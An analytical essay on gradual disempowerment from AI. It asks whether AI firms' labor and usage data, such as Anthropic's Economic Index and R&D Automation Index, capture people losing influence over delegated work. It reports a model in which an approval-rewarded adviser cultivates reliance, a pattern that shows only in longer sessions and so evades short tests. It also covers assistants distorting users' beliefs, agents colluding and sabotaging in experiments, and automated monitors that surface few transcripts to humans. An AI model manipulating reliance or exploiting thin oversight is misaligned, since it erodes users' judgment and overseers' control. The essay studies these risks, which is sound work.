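Usage data would have to predict job losses better than two simpler methods, extending each occupation's recent trend and using the 2023 exposure scores. Suppose that bookkeepers and paralegals have the same theoretical exposure and the same hiring trend in early 2025, but automated use then rises sharply for bookkeeping and stays flat for legal work. If hiring of young bookkeepers fell six months later while hiring of paralegals didn't, and the same thing happened across many such pairs, the usage data would have given early warning. It wouldn't have if hiring usually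 fell before automated use rose. The researchers would also need to report false alarms, occupations in which automation rose but hiring held up, because a government that acted on every rise would spend much of its effort on jobs that weren't in danger.

Changes in hiring would test this better than unemployment would, for the same reasons that unemployment figures didn't show the decline among young workers. Anthropic may be an early case. Wilmers and colleagues found that the share of the company's openings for junior technical staff shrank as its use of agents grew, though evidence from one AI company can't establish a general pattern.

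Workers' expectations are another possible signal. Anthropic compared people's worries with their occupations and found that the share who saw a threat to their job rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. They may be noticing changes at work before those changes appear in official statistics, or they may have read the same news about AI and programmers as everyone else. Asking the same people a year later whether they still had their jobs would help distinguish these explanations.

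Usage data must also be published quickly to give early warning. Anthropic (2026) breaks its usage data down by month but publishes it irregularly. The Current Population Survey comes out every month, usually within a few weeks of the interviews. Payroll data through June 2026 was public in August. If usage changes six months before hiring does but Anthropic publishes the figures five months late, the warning comes only one month before hiring changes.

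## Does handing work to AI mean losing influence over it?

Publishing usage data faster would make it more useful, but the data still wouldn't show what people give up when they hand over a task. Someone who asks Claude to do a piece of work may lose nothing, or may give up control over a decision and be unable to regain it. Both conversations can count as automation, but only a lasting loss of influence is part of gradual disempowerment.

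### Effort, decisions and the ability to take them back

Suppose a manager named Maria buys bed linen for a chain of hotels. One year she asks an AI agent for a report that compares six suppliers on price, quality and delivery. She reads it, calls two suppliers and picks one. The agent has saved her effort and she still makes the decision, although what the report leaves out can influence her choice.

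The next year she asks the agent to pick the supplier and place the order. She has now given up a decision, but she has bought linen for fifteen years, so if the agent picks a company she knows delivers late every summer, she will notice and overrule it.

A few years later Maria retires. Her successor has only ever approved the agent's choices. He has the same right to overrule it, but he doesn't know what a fair price is or which suppliers cut corners, and neither does anyone else in the company. He can ask the agent to explain its choice, but he can't tell whether the explanation is sound. The company can no longer go back to choosing suppliers itself without months of relearning.

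Anthropic's labels would miss most of this. The autonomy score would probably differ between Maria's two requests, but not between Maria and her successor, because they send the agent the same request. They differ in what they know, which a transcript rarely shows.

Giving up a decision isn't harmful in itself. The hotels' owners gave this one to Maria long ago, and they kept their influence because they could question her, get a second opinion or replace her. They would keep it with an AI agent too, as long as somebody could still do those things.

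Not every lost skill matters, either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They consider losing a skill disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. Maria's successor can safely forget how to format a report but still needs to be able to tell a good supplier from a bad one.

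*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she can't find the route alone. Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee no matter what the adviser tells her. By that standard the driver has lost power even if every direction was good, because bad directions would now take her to the wrong place. Sharma and colleagues look at outcomes, so they would see no loss as long as she gets where she wants to go.

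For gradual disempowerment, the better test of influence seems to be which outcomes people can guarantee. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that serve people well while they depend on them but later stop. Good early results would be weak evidence that people could correct those institutions once they began to fail. A guarantee is also harder to measure, because it depends on what would happen in a disagreement that may not have occurred yet.

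Oberman's mathematical model shows how reliance could build up without anyone choosing it. Reliance here means the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each round of advice it changes like this:

new reliance = (1 − decay) × old reliance + cultivation × (1 − old reliance)

Cultivation is how strongly a message encourages people to depend on the adviser, for example through flattery. Decay is how fast people return to their own judgment when the encouragement stops. With invented values of 10% for cultivation and 5% for decay, a person who starts at 10% reliance reaches 18.5% after one round and about 55% after ten. If cultivation then stopped, they would need more than 30 rounds to get back to 10%, though they might recover faster with other values.

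The model also has an adviser that earns a reward whenever the person approves of its answer. If the relationship is long enough, the adviser earns the most by encouraging the person to rely on it early and benefiting from that reliance later. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser follows this strategy in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, so a developer who tested only short sessions would miss this behavior.

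These are proofs about a deliberately simple model, not observations of real assistants. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a different road. Maria did something similar when she read the report and then called two suppliers herself. The more people use AI this way, the less the model applies to them.

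### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic is a good place to look for these effects because its employees delegate so much. Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, usage data and staff surveys with interviews of 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. In March 2026, interactive and autonomous agents together worked more hours than employees for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* By August, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours was 6 to 1 for interactive agents alone, and 19 to 1 in the research organizations.

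The number of hours an agent works is a poor measure of how much it decides. An agent can spend ten hours running an experiment that an engineer designed, or ten seconds choosing which experiment to run. It is more informative that Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. An agent that waits for an answer hasn't taken over the decision about what to do next, so employees are still directing much of this work.

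But the waiting also gives the company a reason to involve people less. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on agents' output. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that they don't discuss whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. If managers treat the waiting as waste, an obvious remedy is to let agents continue without asking. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to create this pressure, but it can arise before any competitor forces the company to change.

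Employees couldn't check everything their AI agents produce. Non-technical staff would need half the work week to read it all. Financial Express gives higher estimates for some departments: 35 hours a week in sales, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

These estimates are based on how much text agents produce, and much of that text doesn't need a reader. The head of a department can be in charge of twelve employees without reading every email they write. So the figures show that people have to choose what to check, and how much control they keep depends on that choice. A saleswoman who reads every message her agent sends to her largest customers, and a random sample of the rest, probably keeps most of her control. If she asks the agent which messages need her attention, she has also delegated part of the supervision.

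Anthropic's employees are building tools to oversee the work they hand to AI. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which means setting up and monitoring agents rather than doing the task itself. It grew from 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In an internal survey that April, 20% of employees reported that their job had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). Because employees do meta-work in Claude sessions, they are partly using Claude to supervise Claude, which helps less if the supervising model tends to make the same mistakes as the model it supervises.

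Some evidence suggests that people still make the decisions. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Infobae reports that Anthropic attributes this to a need to confirm face to face the decisions that one person used to make alone. Company growth probably explains part of the increase, since more colleagues usually mean more meetings. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. If Anthropic's explanation is right, employees have handed much of the execution to AI and are spending some of the saved time making decisions together.

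The quality of the work is harder to judge. Engineers submitted about 5.1 times as many code changes each in May 2026 as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared code by Claude with code by people, using signs of trouble such as later deletions and reversed changes, and found no significant difference. They also caution that more code isn't necessarily better code. Mistakes show up in their indicators only after somebody notices them, so the indicators would also improve if people stopped checking the code.

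People tend to stop checking when a system is reliable. A Drexel University professor warns, according to Inc. Russia, that employees learn from months of dependable AI that checking rarely changes the result, yet employers still expect them to step in when the system fails. If Maria's successor approves 100 orders a week and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, careful checking finds one mistake a week. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, he finds one every ten weeks. He makes fewer bad purchases, but he also gets a tenth of the practice at recognizing them.

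### Who will know enough to overrule it?

Maria learned about linen by doing routine work for years. At Anthropic, junior employees, who learn technical work the same way, fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff since early 2025. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers reported hiring less because of AI.

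Anthropic still hires juniors. The company tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, while the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56%. Even if juniors were still 21% of technical staff at the start of that year, their number would have grown by roughly 80%. Most managers in the survey also didn't report hiring less because of AI, so AI may not be the only reason juniors' share shrank.

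Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company hires more people with experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." This is sensible for a single company, which can recruit people who developed their intuition elsewhere. But if every company does this, fewer people will develop that intuition, and in ten or fifteen years there will be fewer experienced people to recruit. No company has much reason to train beginners who can then leave for a rival, so this is a structural problem in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

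Anthropic's hiring managers have also begun to emphasize autonomy and judgment over knowledge of a particular field. Some judgment carries over between fields, such as knowing when an answer looks too neat. But someone who has never bought linen will struggle to recognize a bad linen contract, however good their general judgment.

Anthropic's employees raised this problem in an earlier study, for which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The engineers could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mostly the tedious parts. Many worried about losing deeper skills such as writing and critiquing code, and people who supervise coding agents have to critique code. The engineers also asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, which left fewer occasions for mentoring.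 The study recorded worries about skill loss but did not measure it. To do so, the company would have to test the same engineers without AI at different times.

Anthropic acknowledged in the 2025 study that its engineers have a privileged position, with early access to new tools and work in a fairly stable field. NDTV reports that the 2026 study also warns that much of what the company does can't be replicated across the economy. A company that has tripled in size can find new roles for people whose work has changed, but a shrinking retailer would have fewer to offer. Employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50% more likely to move between departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

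It isn't clear whether Anthropic's case overstates or understates how much influence an ordinary business would keep over work it hands to AI. Anthropic's employees know Claude's weaknesses better than almost anyone, so they may supervise it better than other companies' employees would, but they may also trust it more.

Anthropic is developing an internal early-warning system for roles that AI may disrupt. According to Financial Express, the system tracks labor demand, productivity and AI adoption. These measures could show that a company needs fewer linen buyers, but not whether the buyers who remain can spot a bad supplier.

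### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct measure of who is in charge of the work, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. This work shapes the next generation of AI systems, so losing control of it could affect everything those systems do.

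The index uses an AL0-to-AL5 scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The right-hand column below illustrates the scale with Maria's purchase.

| Level | Who does the work | Buying linen |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI | Maria compares the bids herself |
| AL1–AL2 | People, with help from AI | AI tidies her spreadsheet |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | The agent drafts each part of the report as she directs |
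| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | She asks for a supplier, and the agent compares the bids and prepares the order |
| AL5 | AI, with no person involved | The agent notices that linen is running low and orders more |

To apply the scale, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned it a level on the scale.

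Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

The index therefore captures more than saved effort. Moving from AL3 to AL4 means giving up many small decisions about how to do a task, and moving to AL5 would mean giving up the choice of task as well. But at AL4 a person still supervises, and the scale doesn't measure how well. Maria in her second year and her successor a few years later would both be at AL4, though only Maria could reliably tell when the agent was wrong.

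The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may look abrupt partly because of where the boundary between levels falls. If Claude's share of a typical task grew from 70% to 80%, and the rater drew the line between "collaborates" and "leads" at 75%, every such task would change level even though people had handed over only a little more. Since most of the work is now at AL3, further modest improvements could quickly move a lot of it to AL4.

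Using Claude as both investigator and rater adds another uncertainty. If 70% of the work were really collaborative and the rater wrongly promoted a tenth of it, the index would be seven points too high. Separating the two roles keeps the investigating model from grading its own findings, but both models could still share a tendency to overestimate what Claude contributes. The low figure for February is somewhat reassuring, because if much of the work was already collaborative then, a rater with this tendency should have placed more than 1% of it at AL4. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic lists two problems: the use of AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method other laboratories could use.

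People outside the company can check only part of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people with access to it were unsure what it meant.

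Anthropic's oversight figures illustrate what "supervises" can mean at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A software monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews finished activity and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

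These monitors check for dangerous behavior, and engineers also read the results of their own agents, so people see more than the 50 transcripts. But supervision at this scale generally means that people examine what software selects for them. If the software misses a kind of failure, the reviewers are unlikely to learn that it exists.

### Losing influence within a single conversation

Sharma and colleagues looked directly for loss of influence in 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai. They used Clio, the same privacy-preserving system as the Economic Index, but assessed whether a conversation could distort what a user believes, values or does. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also worked on the study.

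They call the harm situational disempowerment, and it has three forms. Someone who suspects a friend of betraying her could experience all three. If the assistant confirms a false suspicion, it distorts her view of reality. If it calls the friend "toxic" and she adopts that judgment instead of making her own, it distorts her value judgment. If it writes a message ending the friendship and she sends it, even though it doesn't express what she cares about, it distorts her action.

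Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for these harms, because a transcript usually ends before the user acts. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort a user's view of reality, applied to fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. In some cases the harm seems to have happened, as when users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

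Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This result comes from conversations that users sent feedback on, and the kind of people who do so may have changed over that year. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. If a company trains its models on such ratings, it may reward behavior that weakens users' judgment, much like that of the adviser in Oberman's model, which earns approval round by round. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic-style training uses to predict which answers people prefer. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher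 score.

Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to compete with people who work alone before AI systems compete with people directly. This could lead to gradual disempowerment if those teams win because they are faster, but their output no longer reflects what their human members value. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. Suppose Maria cares how a supplier treats its workers, but her AI agent compares suppliers only on price and delivery. Her company may buy cheaper linen than its rivals and grow, while her concern for workers has less effect on the industry than before.

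However, their study can't show how often this happens. It examined single conversations, whereas Maria's company lost its knowledge over years. It also measured what happened to people rather than what they could still do, so someone who got good results but forgot how to produce them wouldn't count as disempowered. The rate of less than one in a thousand is still reassuring about severe manipulation or delusion in ordinary chats.

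### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

Anthropic linked survey responses from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, sampling up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June 2026 to see how they worked with it. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and they felt that their skills were growing in value. One might expect them to be more uneasy if they were losing influence at work.

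This counts against the idea that people hand over work reluctantly, and some of the optimism is probably justified. If Claude takes the tedious half of a job and leaves the interesting half, the worker gains something. But Anthropic didn't randomly assign people to delegate more or less, so the result reflects who delegates as much as what delegation does to them. Someone with a secure job and a trusting boss can experiment with less risk, and she might have been optimistic without Claude.

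Selection could also explain some of the optimism. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but it acknowledges that those who answered may differ from those who didn't. It also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of American workers. Someone who lost their job to AI and canceled their subscription could not have taken part. Even among respondents, early-career workers reported that AI could do the largest share of their work, and they worried most about losing their jobs.

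A larger and more representative survey would still have the problem that people can be right about their own prospects while the group's position weakens. For example, a translator who doubles her output by letting Claude draft everything can win clients from slower colleagues, so she has good reason to be optimistic. Once all translators do the same, she loses that advantage, and clients may start to question whether they need translators at all. Each translator could have honestly reported good prospects along the way.

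People may also not notice that they are losing influence. In Oberman's driving example, the driver still wants to go to the same places and usually gets there, so nothing feels wrong. Maria's successor would probably say he was satisfied too, because the agent saves him time and the hotels have clean sheets. He would discover what he had lost only if he needed to disagree with the agent.

The optimistic survey respondents and the worried engineers of 2025 may both be right about their skills. Directing Claude well can become more valuable on the job market while the ability to check its work declines from lack of practice. Asking people whether their skills are gaining value would mostly detect the first change.

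More useful questions would be when someone last overruled Claude, what happened next, and whether they could do the task without it for a week. The answers would still be self-reports, so a company could also plant a few mistakes in its agents' work and record who catches them. Anthropic could then compare employees who delegate a lot with those who delegate little. Repeating the test with the same employees every year would show whether they were getting worse at catching mistakes.

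## Does tracking work narrow a risk to society into a question about jobs?

Planting mistakes in an agent's work would test whether employees can still overrule the agent. But Kulveit and colleagues also worry about the influence people have outside work, such as voters' influence over the state or audiences' influence over culture. Their paper lists what researchers would need to measure, so readers can check how much of the danger the companies' data cover.

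### What researchers would have to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest economic measures beyond the labor share. They would measure the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labor and capital. They would also compare wealth in industries that rely heavily on AI with wealth in industries that rely on people.

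For culture, they would track how much of what people widely read, watch and hear comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are. They also want tests of whether AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies, because most existing tests cover science and other subjects where answers are easy to score.

The proposed political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still work. One proposal is to use the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. Another is to track how changes in one system affect the others, for example through AI's part in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

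The table compares this list with what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The ratings are judgments, and neither company designed its data for this purpose.

| Proposed measure | Closest company data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share of GDP | None needed, since governments publish it | Covered by official statistics |
| AI's share of GDP | Agent hours at Anthropic, tokens per business user at OpenAI | Absent |
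| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Autonomy scores, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Partly covered |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Experimental markets among Anthropic employees | Absent outside experiments |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centered industries | Usage by occupation, without wealth | Absent |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Types of output Claude produces, without their audience | Partly covered |
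| Relationships between people and AI | Share of personal use, studies of individual conversations | Partly covered |
| AI in law, policy and security forces | Use for legal tasks, without showing whether a court or ministry is the user | Partly covered |
| Complexity of laws, strength of democratic mechanisms | None apparent | Absent |
| Feedback between the economy, culture and the state | None apparent | Absent |

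Kulveit and colleagues would like similar measures for narrower systems such as research and education. The companies have more to offer on these systems. Anthropic, for example, analyzed 207,000 research sessions to find out how scientists use Claude.

Some of the gaps exist because nobody knows how to fill them. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $2,000 a year for Claude to do work that once earned a junior lawyer $80,000 a year. National accounts divide income mainly into pay and profit. The $2,000 ends up as somebody's pay or profit, and the $78,000 saving becomes profit at the law firm unless it lowers its prices. The accounts don't show how much AI contributed. A researcher could put the figure at $2,000 by counting AI companies' revenue, or at $80,000 by counting the work AI replaced.

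Counting the corporate decisions made by AI raises a similar problem. Suppose a company's board makes 20 major decisions in a year, receives an AI system's recommendation on 15 of them, and follows 14 of those recommendations. AI made none of the decisions if we credit whoever signs them, but 70% if we credit whoever proposed the chosen option. Neither figure shows how often the board would have chosen the same option without the advice.

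The complexity of legislation is a doubtful measure because laws could become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Tax codes, for example, were hard to read long before AI. AI could also make a law easier to understand by explaining it in plain language, even if the text grew longer.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has the same difficulty with its scale of human agency, which runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence) and is meant only as conceptual shorthand. The paper does not specify how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still challenge, so nobody could yet use the scale to rate a real country.

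### What Anthropic's trading experiments measure

Unsupervised spending looks easier to measure because it is counted in dollars. Anthropic has set up two markets in which AI agents trade on behalf of its employees. In the first, *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed participants about what they wanted to sell, their asking prices and how they liked to negotiate. Each then got a custom agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Afterwards, the participants met in person to exchange the goods.

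According to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a budget of $100. AI agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, without asking anyone for approval. But Anthropic created the market and its rules, so the total doesn't indicate how much people let agents spend in ordinary life.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with their agent's.

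After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so they agreed on about 27, whereas random guessing would give 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but the agent still got about four in ten comparisons wrong. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

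Anthropic then repeated every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. People usually control an agent through instructions, but if this result holds in real markets, the model they can afford may affect what they get more than the instructions they give it.

Project Swap measures how well an agent represents someone who has already delegated to it. This is useful to know, but everyone in the experiment delegated by design, so it doesn't measure delegated economic decisions in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues mean.

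More worryingly, participants in the earlier experiment whose agents ran on Haiku, a smaller and less capable Claude model, got worse deals than those whose agents ran on Opus. Mint reports that they didn't seem to notice. If this happened in real markets, people could keep getting worse deals for years without complaining.

Brokers and payment companies are better placed to count real cases. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes amateur investors who let agents trade for them. The brokerage Moomoo began offering this in April 2026, and its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year.

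McDonald's estimate deserves some caution because he is forecasting the success of his own product. A share of trading volume can also exaggerate how much people delegate. One investor in the article gave his agent a list of criteria for trades, so he made the main choice once and the agent applied it many times. Still, monthly figures on this share from a broker would come closer to measuring unsupervised spending than the AI companies' usage data do.

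### How employment can hold steady while workers' share falls

Even a perfect record of jobs could miss the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose an economy doubles its output while its labor share falls from 60% to 35%, and everyone keeps their job:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labor share | 60% | 35% |
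| Labor income | 60 | 70 |
| Income per worker | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| All other income | 40 | 130 |

Average pay has risen by 17% and nobody is out of work, so an economist who looked for layoffs or wage cuts would find neither. Yet workers' share of income has fallen by 42%, and all other income has more than tripled. If the people and companies that receive that other income decide what to invest in, workers now have much less say over what the economy builds.

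Workers would probably notice this less if it happened quickly. If output grew by about 7% a year, it would double in ten years and pay would rise by about 1.5% a year, which most people would probably find normal. If output grew by 3% a year, doubling would take more than 23 years and pay would rise by less than 0.7% a year. Workers would probably complain long before output had doubled. Good wage figures are therefore most misleading when growth is fast, which is also when AI would be changing the economy most.

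The labor share, however, leaves out the income people receive from capital they own. If the workers in the example own a quarter of the capital through pensions and savings, they also receive 10 of the 40 units of other income at first and 32.5 of the 130 later. Their share of all income then falls from 70% to about 51%, a smaller drop than in the labor share.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would preserve people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough to keep power when technology drives rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. The example shows that wealthy people can lose influence, but it is weaker evidence that people in general can lose it to machines, because the aristocrats lost it to other people.

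A more direct danger is that owners stop making the decisions. A shareholder who lets an AI system manage her portfolio keeps the income but no longer chooses which companies to fund or how to vote at their meetings. Official statistics would still record her profits as a person's income, which is a good reason to measure AI's control over spending separately from who owns the capital.

### How counting jobs could narrow the response

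One can argue from Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and from the research that Anthropic supports, that AI companies reduce their concern to jobs. Kulveit and colleagues don't make this accusation themselves, and they published their paper shortly before Anthropic launched the Economic Index.

What people measure tends to affect what research they fund. Anthropic said its Economic Futures Program aimed to respond to AI's effects on the labor market and the global economy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, it suggested research on GDP, the speed of AI adoption and changes in the labor market. Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for projects that researchers could finish within six months, and it encouraged economists with strong quantitative backgrounds to apply. These terms suit an analysis of payroll records but would hardly suit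 a political scientist's five-year study of how much a city council came to rely on AI.

Anthropic's own economists have similar interests. The company's *Economic Research* page lists an analysis of 100,000 Claude conversations, which found that AI reduces the time a task takes by 80% on average. That figure doesn't measure whether people still use their own judgment. A planning official who writes a report in one hour instead of five saves 80% of the time whether she weighs the options herself or signs whatever Claude recommends.

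However, the research agenda includes some questions about influence. One priority in Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, the page for its research fund, is to find out what difference it makes when workers have a voice in how their company organizes work around AI. This question is about who makes decisions, though only within the workplace.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a theory of how a narrow focus could do lasting harm. Sahoo argues that institutions spend their resources on visible crises, such as unemployment, even when they know a slower structural problem matters more. Each crisis uses up money and takes experts away from long-term work, until the institution can no longer do that work. In the paper's simulation, people's ability to challenge AI decisions declines past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years,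 or 25 to 35 years with safeguards.

This is weak evidence against economic tracking. The simulation's timelines depend on Sahoo's assumptions, and he describes a future in which far more advanced AI already helps allocate public resources. Still, a legislature that gets regular figures on employment, and none on who makes decisions, will plausibly pass laws mostly about employment.

The usual remedies for job loss may also fail to restore influence. Suppose a city replaces its planning clerks with an AI system, and a public program retrains all of them as nurses. Employment recovers fully, but the planning office no longer has clerks who could refuse an improper order from the mayor. Kulveit and colleagues believe this kind of discretion helps keep governments tied to human interests.

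Income support has a similar weakness. In the example above, suppose the government taxes 50 of the 130 units of other income and gives them to workers. Workers again receive 60% of the total (120 of 200 units), so figures on household income would show a full recovery. But about 42% of workers' income now depends on a decision the government could reverse, which is the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. For example, a government could threaten to withhold payments from people who protest.

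People who depend on public payments can still have political power. Many retired Americans depend on Social Security, and politicians are very reluctant to cut it because retirees vote in large numbers. This example is encouraging, but taxes on other people's work pay for most of those benefits. A state funded by AI profits would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens, so the example is only partial evidence of how such a state would treat them.

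### Why labor is still a reasonable place to start

Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of people's influence depends on others needing their labor, which is also a good reason to track work. If employers still need as many people and labor's share of income doesn't fall, this source of influence remains strong. The companies' data can help show whether that need is shrinking.

The economy still needs a lot of physical work from people. In a study of American jobs, Anthropic found that robots can already do about three quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of them. This limits how far the labor share could fall in the near future. But since robots can already do many of these tasks, a large fall in their price could quickly weaken that limit.

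Job losses don't come first in every version of the process. Ministers could let AI decide what goes into their policies while every civil servant keeps a job. People could come to prefer AI companions to each other at a time of full employment. Inside companies, workers can lose control of decisions before they lose their jobs, as when Maria's successor kept his post but approved whatever the agent chose. In all of these cases, employment figures would show the change late.

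Another argument for tracking work is that a partial measure is better than none. No well-tested index of human influence exists yet to use instead of the Economic Index. A partial measure does harm mainly when people mistake it for a complete one, for example if a government takes stable unemployment as proof that people have lost no influence. Anthropic could reduce this risk with little effort by listing, in each edition, the kinds of influence its data do not cover.

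A company that can classify a million conversations to measure work, without employees reading them, can use the same tools to study other questions. Sharma and colleagues did this when they looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs and actions. A similar study could measure how often people use Claude to decide about another person's benefits, criminal sentence or school place, although it would not show what happens after the conversation ends.

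Anthropic studies more than economics. Its research page lists 30 posts by a Societal Impacts team and 28 by the Economics team. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a prediction similar to Kulveit and colleagues'. It notes that today's institutions are built on the assumption that people can oversee them at human speed, and predicts that some will become hybrids of people and AI, while others will consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper. In experiments with groups of Claude agents, the company found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

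The companies have studied some wider effects, but experiments on groups of agents can't show how many institutions have changed, and a single study can't show a trend. The companies repeat their economic measurements more regularly than any others, so these are the most likely to shape what policymakers notice.

### What if people push back?

The objection that economic tracking is too narrow is strongest if gradual disempowerment is a realistic danger. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that events would unfold as smoothly as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. He argues that the feedback in their scenario only makes things worse, while real societies also have negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. In his view, the scenario treats people as onlookers while technology determines what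 happens to them.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. He notes that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the workers earlier machines replaced.

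These examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking often didn't last. Professionals may find it easier to organize, but a strike by lawyers would achieve little if their clients could get the same work from AI.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has long protected workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks a global and permanent loss of influence is less likely than several different outcomes. But differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay cautious. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. Tight control of AI by a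 ruling party also doesn't necessarily give citizens more influence.

The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI disrupts society enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before the technology arrives. A forecast of disempowerment might then turn out wrong because people who believed it acted to prevent that outcome.

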